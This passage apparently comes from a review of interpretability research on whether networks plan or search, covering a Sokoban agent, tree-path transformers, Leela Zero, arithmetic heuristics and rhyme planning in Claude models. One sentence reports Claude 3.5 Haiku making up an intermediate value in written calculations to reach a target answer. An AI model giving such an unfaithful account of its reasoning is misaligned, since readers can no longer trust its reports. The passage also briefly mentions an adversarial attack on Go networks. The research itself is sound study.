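The network makes that choice separately on each square. In the short-term box channels, each direction has positive weights to itself and negative weights to the others. If down and right are both active on a square, each lowers the other, and the stronger one's lead grows a little at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The long-term channels are not part of it, so they can keep a later push that conflicts with the next one.

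The researchers built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible by the second tick of the first step, when the down and right channels have similar values on the box's square. The network chooses down for that square at the third tick of the second step, the sixth tick overall, and continues extending the routes until the eighth.

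A smaller board shows how the steps fit together. The layout and numbers are illustrative, not taken from the network. The wall is #, the box starts on A and the target is on H. The drawing leaves out the squares where the agent would stand.

```
A  B  C
D  #  E
F  G  H
```

One route goes through A, D, F and G, and the other through A, B, C and E. If the encoder's kernels reach only the box's square and the squares next to the target, they mark A for both down and right, G for right and E for down. One tick later, the forward kernels mark D for down and B for right, while the backward kernels mark F for right and C for down. Both routes are now marked without gaps from the box to the target. The stopping signals cancel any spread into the centre wall, the outer wall or the target.

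Suppose that the values on A then change at every tick by the rule

new down = 1.6 × down − 0.6 × right

new right = 1.5 × right − 0.6 × down

with any result below 0 set to 0. The one difference between the directions is that down supports itself slightly more strongly, as it does in the real network.

| Tick | What happens on the board | Down on A | Right on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The encoder marks A, E and G | 0.50 | 0.50 |
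| 3 | The kernels mark B, C, D and F, completing both routes | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Down gains on right | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 5 | The gap widens | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 6 | Down wins | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The weights give down a small initial advantage, although nothing about the level favours it. Mutual suppression increases this advantage until down wins completely, within four ticks. The real network also breaks the tie through a fixed difference between the weights for the two directions.

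Without the negative weights, the network no longer chooses between the two directions. In the toy version, each direction's value then depends only on itself, so both grow. If values can't exceed 1, both are at 1 after two ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues did the equivalent by setting to zero the kernels that connect the box-down and box-right channels. The route that starts to the right was no longer suppressed, so both routes stayed active.

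They showed this on a level they had designed for it, so the size of the effect in ordinary levels is less certain. But this result goes further than the evidence from probes. The 2024 study found no sign that the agent held several plans at once. Here, the activations contain two complete routes, which affect each other through identified weights, and cutting those weights stops the network from settling on one. This shows that the network compares alternatives, which evidence of look-ahead alone doesn't establish. The network compares them one square at a time and never gives a whole route a single score.

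### From the chosen route to a move

The agent still has to walk to the box and push it from the correct side. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square. For example, the agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17 one square higher, which is where the agent must stand to push the box down. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box, and their own stopping signals at the agent and the boxes. The copying fits Bush and colleagues' suggestion that the box routes come first.

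The network picks the next move out of the whole route with its grid next action channels, which keep only the agent-movement value on the agent's square. A pooling step then copies the highest value on the board to every square of a pooled next action channel. The final MLP computes the move probabilities from the pooled channels.

### Why the shorter route usually wins

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which in a planning program estimates how good each option is. High activation helps a stretch of route survive, negative values from obstacles lower that activation, and the kernels pass both kinds of evidence along the route. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function". The abstract of the conference paper does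 not use the term.

The researchers found that the path activations do not reflect the length of a route, although a good estimate of value should, since each step reduces the agent's reward. The agent still normally takes the shorter of two routes that both solve the level, because the shorter route's pieces need fewer extensions and meet sooner. Once they meet, the winner-takes-all mechanism strengthens that route and deletes any others for the same box.

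If this explanation is right, a head start should let a longer route win. The researchers tested this on a level with a long and a short route, setting the network's starting activations so that both routes already extended to two squares from the target. The network extended both and chose the longer one because it reached the target with higher activation through the linear kernels, not because of anything in the reward.

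The test covers one specially prepared level, and the starting state would not occur in normal play. It is useful because it separates a route's length from how soon the network finishes assembling it, which almost always go together. Preferring the route that is finished first works well as a substitute for counting steps, since a ten-square route usually takes longer to assemble than a five-square one.

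The network does seem to have some information about length elsewhere. The researchers think, but haven't shown, that its estimate of future reward probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the network can estimate how much reward a long plan will lose but doesn't use the estimate when it chooses between routes. This mismatch between the training reward and what the network selects for is part of the researchers' case for calling the agent a mesa-optimizer.

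### Larger boards

In levels much larger than the training levels, a planned route fades before it reaches its end. The original network can't extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Longer unbroken routes were probably rare in training, so the fading did little harm there.

If the extension kernels build the plan, strengthening them should make routes reach further. As a rough illustration, suppose a route keeps 85% of its activation at each extension. After 15 squares, about 9% is left. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share kept at each extension to 0.85 × 1.2, or 102%, so the route no longer fades.

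Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that carry activations between ticks and between layers by a constant, with no further training. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved a 16-by-16 zigzag level that the original had failed, and similar levels up to 25 by 25. Thinking steps had not helped the original network with such levels, probably because a route faded as fast as it grew.

They also enlarged the level with the dead end to 40 by 40. The original network failed it, but the rescaled network extended its plan further and solved it. The main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but an appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck at 1.4. The result supports the idea that extension strength limits the length of a plan, but the useful range of factors may be narrow.

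On these boards the researchers again replaced the final MLP with a 135-parameter probe, which picks the same move as the MLP 77.9% of the time. The probe may therefore cause some failures on large boards, although it was good enough for the agent to solve the 40-by-40 level.

### Other training runs and open questions

A single trained network might have reached its solution by accident, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Each had between 28 and 36 planning channels, while the original had 38 in the same comparison. All four had developed similar linear extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern, in which directions strengthen themselves and weaken each other. The extension kernels therefore seem to be a reliable result of this training.

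All five networks share an architecture that passes information between neighbouring squares, which makes it natural to build a route one square at a time. The researchers acknowledge that a transformer, a ResNet, or the same kind of network trained on another game might learn a different algorithm.

The 21 unlabeled channels are another gap. A regression on the board and the future moves still predicts them with a correlation of 40.2%, so some of them probably carry information about the plan. The researchers call these channels heuristics and say they are sometimes important, especially in harder levels. They are confident that the channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next action almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, since a channel can predict an action accurately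 even if other channels also influence that action.

The account also explains little about why the network grows routes in one direction rather than another. Routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle should make no difference, but it sometimes leads the network to a different plan that isn't better. These cases suggest that the choice depends partly on learned rules that nobody has identified.

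The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels record where each box will go, and the long-term channels let two routes share a square, but the researchers cannot explain what determines when the agent switches boxes.

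## Search procedures and stored patterns in other networks

Each kernel in the Sokoban agent applies a simple local rule, such as marking the next square along a route. The rival explanation, that apparent planning comes from a large collection of heuristics, also starts from simple local rules. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, describes a network with several heuristics in each layer, whose outputs feed later layers, and adds that this doesn't rule out search.

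The presence of local rules therefore doesn't show whether a network runs a procedure or relies on stored patterns. The two differ in how the network uses a rule's result. In a procedure, the network applies the same kind of step to the result of the previous step, so it can solve unfamiliar problems that don't need more steps than it can perform. In a collection of stored patterns, each rule responds to its own pattern and adds a little to the scores of some outputs, so the network has little basis for choosing an output when a problem matches few of the rules.

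### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees, and it learned a procedure for doing so. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent. The prompt lists the 15 edges of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root, and the transformer writes out the path from root to goal. It has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. By the researchers' formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, so it can't have memorized them.

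In one of their examples the root is 9, the goal is 11, and the tree has two branches:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The only choice is the first step, 1 or 7. In layer 1, the attention head copies the start of each edge onto the position of its end, so the position for 11 now also holds 10. The head also copies the goal, 11, to the last position in the prompt, where the network produces its answer. In layer 2, the head finds the edge that ends at 11 and copies its start, 10, to the last position. Layer 3 does the same for 10 and gets 12. Layers 4, 5 and 6 get 6, 0 and 15 in the same way.

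Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. With six layers, the chain can climb five edges, because layer 1 only prepares the information. In this tree, the chain stops at 15, four edges below the root, and the network still has not determined whether to start with 1 or 7.

To get further, the network runs several chains at once. It stores the extra ones at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, which the researchers call register tokens. Two register tokens affect the answer in this tree. The table shows how they could help, with starting nodes chosen for illustration:

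| Layer | Last position | Register token A | Register token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (the goal) | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 (the root) |
| 5 | Copies A's chain and reaches 13 | | |
| 6 | Copies B's chain and reaches 9 by way of 1 | | |

The network can now output 1. But register tokens start from nodes selected before the goal appears in the prompt, and a given position usually starts from the same node number in every tree, so the chain needed for a long path may be missing. As a fallback, the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This avoids dead ends one step away, but it doesn't help here because both 1 and 7 have children.

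To test the account, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output from a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the layer 3 head writes only the node two edges above the goal, this replacement should not reduce performance. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Replacing the contents of the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, although training used shuffled lists.

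Under the definitions used earlier, this is look-ahead without search. The network computes later steps of the path and uses them to choose the next one, but it never has to compare alternatives as it climbs from the goal.

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so searching backward from the goal can branch. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found a different procedure in small transformers trained on such graphs. The network stores the set of nodes reachable from each node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, then 1 can reach 5. The search distance can double with each layer, whereas backward chaining adds only one edge per layer. The researchers traced a chain of merges leading to the answer in almost all test cases for the trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

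### A distant stone in Go

The Go network Leela Zero, which is separate from the chess network Leela, is a mixed case. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly leaves the defender's group with one liberty, and the two players' stones run diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless a defending stone further along the diagonal, called a ladder breaker, lets it escape. Whether to continue a ladder can therefore depend on a stone far away.

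Du (2023), in *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, tested the network without external search on 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether they had a ladder breaker. The network gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied the activations of channel 118 in the first five layers from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. This reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, which would lower a 39.7% probability to about 5.6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

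Information can travel only two points per layer in this network. In Du's example, the breaker's position needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 separates the two boards at about that depth. This leaves few layers for playing out the ladder move by move, though a signal spreading along the diagonal could be that fast.

However, channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel may respond to certain arrangements of stones, while other parts of the network determine whether they matter. This doesn't rule out a procedure, because Brinkmann's transformer also computes chains before determining whether it will need them. Du could trace only part of how the channel's signal forms.

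A commenter on Du's post pointed to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and concluded that such networks learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics". The evidence on ladders is compatible with that view but doesn't establish it.

### Arithmetic and Othello

The clearest evidence of stored patterns comes from arithmetic, where correct answers might suggest step-by-step calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get most answers right.

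The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 160, and a third those that end in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, so the network can give the right answer without borrowing from the tens column.

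Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that the rule applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Prompts that the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average than those it answered correctly, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

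The researchers defined the types after inspecting the neurons, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognize. They also point out that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads separate digits might learn something closer to written arithmetic.

The Othello network described earlier also relies on many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already pieces on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. As stated, the rule covers one stretch of one row, so the same capture a row lower would need another rule.

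Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a particular square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the square legal. The neurons' effect is therefore specific to their pattern, but in most cases other mechanisms keep the move available. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of a circuit that tracks flipped pieces from move to move without using such pattern-matching rules.

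Singh and colleagues report that linear probes read Othello-GPT's internal board with over 99% accuracy if they label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This mostly removes the earlier worry that a nonlinear probe was computing the board itself instead of reading it from the network. A network can build an accurate representation, one that affects its output, partly from many narrow rules. The chess network's representation of future moves could be built the same way.

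### Tests that separate the explanations

Four tests can help to distinguish a procedure from stored patterns, although each has a weakness:

| Test | Expected from a procedure | Expected from stored patterns | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or altered problems | Success wherever the same steps apply | Failure on unfamiliar cases, even easy ones | A procedure may also have learned limits |
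| Extra computation | Each round extends the reach | Little gain once the rules have acted | Extra rounds also help information spread |
| Reuse of parts | The same step handles successive stages | Different parts handle different cases | Some designs force reuse |
| Depth of failure | A limit that follows from the mechanism | Errors where training examples were rare | The two limits may coincide |

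A network that has learned a real search procedure can still fail just beyond its training range, as one relying on stored patterns would. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained a six-layer network on graphs where it had to look up to 12 steps ahead. The network also handled 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer. Depth wasn't the limit, since six layers could cover 64 steps if each layer doubled the distance. The network often merged smaller sets of reachable nodes than it could have, and training had not required it to merge larger ones.

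The chance of successfully training an eight-layer network fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help on graphs of 31 nodes. These networks were tiny, and the researchers say much larger ones might learn to search.

Altered problems can be more informative, particularly if they are no harder than familiar ones. Du found that Leela Zero judged ladders much less accurately when the part already on the board was unusually short or unusually long. That length should not affect a program that plays out the rest of the ladder. Du suspects that the longer ones were rare in training because players seldom play ladders out.

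*Adversarial policies in Go* describes an attack on Go programs that also works on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. The attacker won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, even though ELF OpenGo ran 80,000 search simulations per move. According to the commenter on Du's post, one version of the attack makes the network misjudge a large ring of stones. The commenter suspects that the network passes partial counts from stone to stone and so counts the same feature repeatedly around the ring. If so, the failure comes from a procedure that doesn't handle loops, and failing on an altered problem isn't always a sign of stored patterns.

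In mazes, researchers can move the goal and leave everything else unchanged. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Its choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after they accounted for the number of steps. If the network chose by route length, only the number of steps should matter. Changing one activation out of 32,768 often sent it towards a new location. The network therefore has a target that researchers can edit, but this doesn't show that it plans a route there.

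Transformers trained on mazes also represent which squares connect, according to studies cited in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026). A network could have this map of the current maze without a method for finding a way through it. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) offers a benchmark for a more basic question, whether a network that predicts the result of each action has learned reusable rules or only local correlations. It keeps training and validation mazes separate and proposes testing whether what a network learns in small mazes carries over to other mazes.

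Extra computation helps most clearly when a network can continue from its own partial answer. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) trained a network to give routes of up to 100 steps through mazes of 39 by 39 squares. For longer routes, the researchers applied the network repeatedly, each time continuing from the end of its last partial route. This gave nearly perfect results at that maze size, but performance tapered off at 99 by 99, which they suspect is due to the larger distance between start and goal. Because they controlled the repetition from outside the network, the result shows that its partial routes can be joined together, but not that it can compute a longer route internally.

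A language model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies whether this lets a one-layer transformer solve trees like Brinkmann's. The written steps have to go from the goal up to the root and then back down. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, three layers were enough for every graph size tested when the model wrote out its search, but larger graphs were still harder to learn.

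Reuse is better evidence when the network's design doesn't require it. The Sokoban agent's design guarantees some reuse, but Brinkmann's transformer has separate weights in each layer, and training still gave layers 2 to 6 the same job, with each starting from the previous layer's result. In arithmetic, by contrast, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. The chess head that Jenner and colleagues found is an intermediate case. It copies information between squares all over the board, but one head in one layer can't show that the network builds each step of a line from the previous one.

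The depth at which a network fails is most informative when researchers can predict it from the mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues calculated a limit of five edges from the number of layers, and the register tokens began to matter at the depth expected from that limit. The Sokoban agent allowed a stronger test, because strengthening the kernels that extend its routes let it solve larger levels without further training.

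## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model writes one token at a time and can't change what it has already written. This makes rhyming couplets awkward, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and also fit the words before it.

The model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choosing a suitable word at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Choosing the rhyme first is possible because the model computes activations at every position, and attention heads at later positions can copy from them. A word represented at the line break would therefore stay available throughout the next line. Next-token training can also encourage this strategy, since an error on a later word adjusts the computation at earlier positions too.

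### Reading later words from one position

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that language models hold information about later words. They studied how much a single hidden state (the residual stream at one token after one layer) reveals about upcoming text in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers.

In one example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The experimenters copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model produced the same words. The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial tokens, tuned for each layer to bring out the information. With these, GPT-J recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on token-pair statistics. Accuracy for that token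 peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer.

The test was easier than it sounds because the experimenters had already supplied "New" when they checked for "York", and they sampled only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. They looked no more than three tokens past that next token.

Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning, and Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why doing so would be a mistake. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them. Showing look-ahead requires an intervention, as it did with Leela.

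### Features and attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, intervened on represented words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They first needed a way to find the represented words. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using units that are easier to label. The simplest kind of transcoder takes the numbers h that enter an MLP and computes

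z = f(W₁h + b₁)

MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂

where training sets W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and f is a fixed function. The entries of z are the features. Training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input, so a feature that does become active often corresponds to one concept, such as a particular word. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and a feature in one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

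The researchers build a replacement model by swapping Haiku's MLPs for the transcoder. It doesn't match Haiku exactly, so for each prompt they add the difference back as error nodes, which they can't interpret. They also fix the attention weights at their values from Haiku's own run on the prompt.

An attribution graph is a diagram of what the replacement model computes on one prompt. Its nodes include input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node directly raises or lowers another. The researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand.

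For example, one prompt is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the same features inside Haiku and observed what Haiku wrote. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results. They trusted effects on Haiku's output more than effects on other features, because their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on features in advance.

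### Candidate rhymes at the line break

The main poetry prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues built the attribution graph for "rabbit", they found an important part of it on the line break, before the second line begins. They had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line to produce the word.

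The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active on the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

Some further features promote parts of a candidate, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

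The features for candidate rhyme words are active only on the line break. Haiku also stores other information on line breaks, such as features for a harmful request, which often appear on those after the user's message. Brinkmann's small tree-climbing transformer similarly stored its extra chains at commas.

### Replacing the planned word

To test whether Haiku uses the candidate words, the researchers suppressed them at the line break and inserted others. Both changes strongly affected the probability of the final word.

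To test whether position matters, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that adding a "green" feature anywhere makes the model more likely to write "green". The model seems to read the planned word from one place.

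To see how often this works, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They give these examples of success:

| Subject of the poem | Original last word | Line with "rabbit" inserted | Line with "green" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | night | "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" | "Upon the meadow's verdant green" |
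| Rain | all | "Soft and slow like a timid hare" | "And all the world is wet and green" |
| Boxes of books | might | "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" |
| A bot named Claude | flawed | "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" | "who tried to be helpful and green" |

None of these new endings rhymes with the poem's first line, so the inserted word overrode the rhyme. Haiku would also have been very unlikely to end these lines with "rabbit" by chance. Most of the lines are grammatical and lead naturally to the new word, even when the subject makes this difficult. In the book poem, for example, the pages hop and bounce to lead up to "rabbit".

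One of the listed successes ends in "hare", not "rabbit", so the inserted feature may represent the animal as well as the word. The 70% may also include lines that end in a related word.

These interventions are also stronger than just removing or adding a plan. In the Dallas example, the researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of only deleting it. Like other steering, this may push Haiku outside its normal range, but the same push at other tokens had no effect, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation for the results.

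### The words in between

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words before it so that the later word will fit. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the model doesn't need to know the answer to write "is", so this would be forward planning only.

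The changes to the last word of the couplet show forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The "rabbit" features on the line break appeared in this graph too. They activated features that are typically active before phrases such as "like a", and those features promoted "like". A comparison is a convenient way to end a line about a hungry person with "rabbit".

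When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku stopped writing the comparison and chose words that led to "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the line then ended in "a powerful habit". The researchers also had Haiku regenerate the whole line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment, and found that the sentence structure changed to suit the new ending.

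This is the study's strongest evidence that Haiku looks ahead. The altered word comes three words before the rhyme, so it isn't just part of a fixed phrase ending in "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku working backward in its written calculations. When it had a target answer, it made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

The evidence that Haiku searches is weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active on the line break, and suppressing one leads Haiku to rhyme with the other, so the model represents at least two alternatives at once. But the poetry experiments don't identify a step that compares them, like the suppression between routes in the Sokoban agent, so they don't show how Haiku selects "rabbit". The carrot in the first line may simply make the "rabbit" features more active from the start.

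A planned rhyme is also simpler than the Sokoban agent's plan, which covers a whole route. Haiku represents the word that will end the line and leaves the words before it to later steps. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that more complex plans can't work this way, because the model can't have a separate feature for every possible plan. They leave open how it might combine features to represent a complex plan.

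### How much the poetry case covers

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may improvise in the other half, or the transcoder may have missed the features. The 70% success rate measures how often Haiku follows a planned word that the researchers insert, not how often it plans a word by itself.

The detailed account and its two graphs cover one couplet. An attribution graph applies to a single prompt, and the researchers say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, and acknowledge that the limits of their tools bias which cases they selected.

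The graphs also leave out part of the computation. The error nodes cover whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and the graph doesn't show what happens in them. The fixed attention weights leave another gap. The plan is on the line break, and Haiku needs it at "like" and at "rabbit", so attention heads have to copy it there. The graph includes the result of this copying, but it doesn't explain which heads do it or why they copy from the line break. In Leela, by contrast, Jenner and colleagues identified one head that carries information about the 3rd move back to the 1st.

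### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests a planned rhyme in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study uses a new tool, the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for the average effect of the later layers:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

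The derivative measures how much a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and token t shifts the final layer's activations at the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged it over tokens and 1,000 prompts. The matrix W turns the final activations into a score for each word. Each single-token word therefore has a direction in the activations at each layer, and moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output the word next or later in the text.

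The first line of the test couplet was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "fight" and for "light", and swapped the two amounts without changing anything else. The ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

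This result supports the 2025 finding in a second Claude model, using a method that doesn't depend on a transcoder. The swap is also more precise than inserting "green", because it replaces one suitable rhyme with another. But the test shows less than the one on Haiku in two ways. The researchers made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet used a plan stored at the line break. The changed word also comes directly before the rhyme, so Sonnet might have picked "morning light" as a single phrase.

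The couplet is a single example. The researchers also tested a larger sample of 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying the spider when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the intermediate step changed the answer as expected in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the method can change a concept the model is using, but they don't measure how often the model plans a rhyme.

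Another experiment removed Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 then classified sentiment about as well as before, but wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. Sonnets are among the texts most likely to require planned rhymes, but the removal also damaged summaries and translations, so the drop could come from losing other information about the text.

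Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Nainani and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot couplet by improvising, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets.

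## Tests of planning in open-weight language models

Most tests of planning in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, use Qwen from Alibaba, Gemma from Google, or Llama from Meta. Each family comes in several sizes, measured in billions of parameters, so Gemma-3-27B has 27 billion. Most models come in a base version, trained only to predict the next token, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

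### Planning versus improvising

After the first line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B writes "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme alone doesn't show whether the model chose "habit" at the line break or only after writing "crunchy".

If an early representation leads the model to write "habit", the model is planning forward. If the representation also shapes the words leading up to it, the model is planning backward too. The representation may hold only a property of the word, such as its rhyme. If it affects the output only when the word is due, the model is improvising.

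Nainani and colleagues turned this into a rule that a program can apply to any prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that reconstructs the same activations it reads. A feature at a given layer and token counts as a plan for a later token if it passes two tests:

1. The direction W that the feature adds to the activations points toward the later token, meaning the token is among those whose scores W raises most.
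2. Subtracting αW at that layer and token, where α sets the strength, changes the next token and at least one token after it, and removes the later token from the output.

The second test requires only that the words in between change. Hanna and Ameisen also require those words to form a context that suits the planned word. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, similarly count backward planning as successful only if the words in between make the planned word more likely. A model could pass the second test and fail both of these stricter versions.

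### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning for a single word by giving Qwen-3 models sentences to complete, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, and it can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it already has some information about the noun.

The test set has 458 descriptions, of which 105 call for "an". All five models, from 0.6B to 14B, wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that call for it. Only the 14B model did as well on "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between.

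The smaller models could often produce the answer but didn't use it early enough to choose the right words before it. In a related test, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

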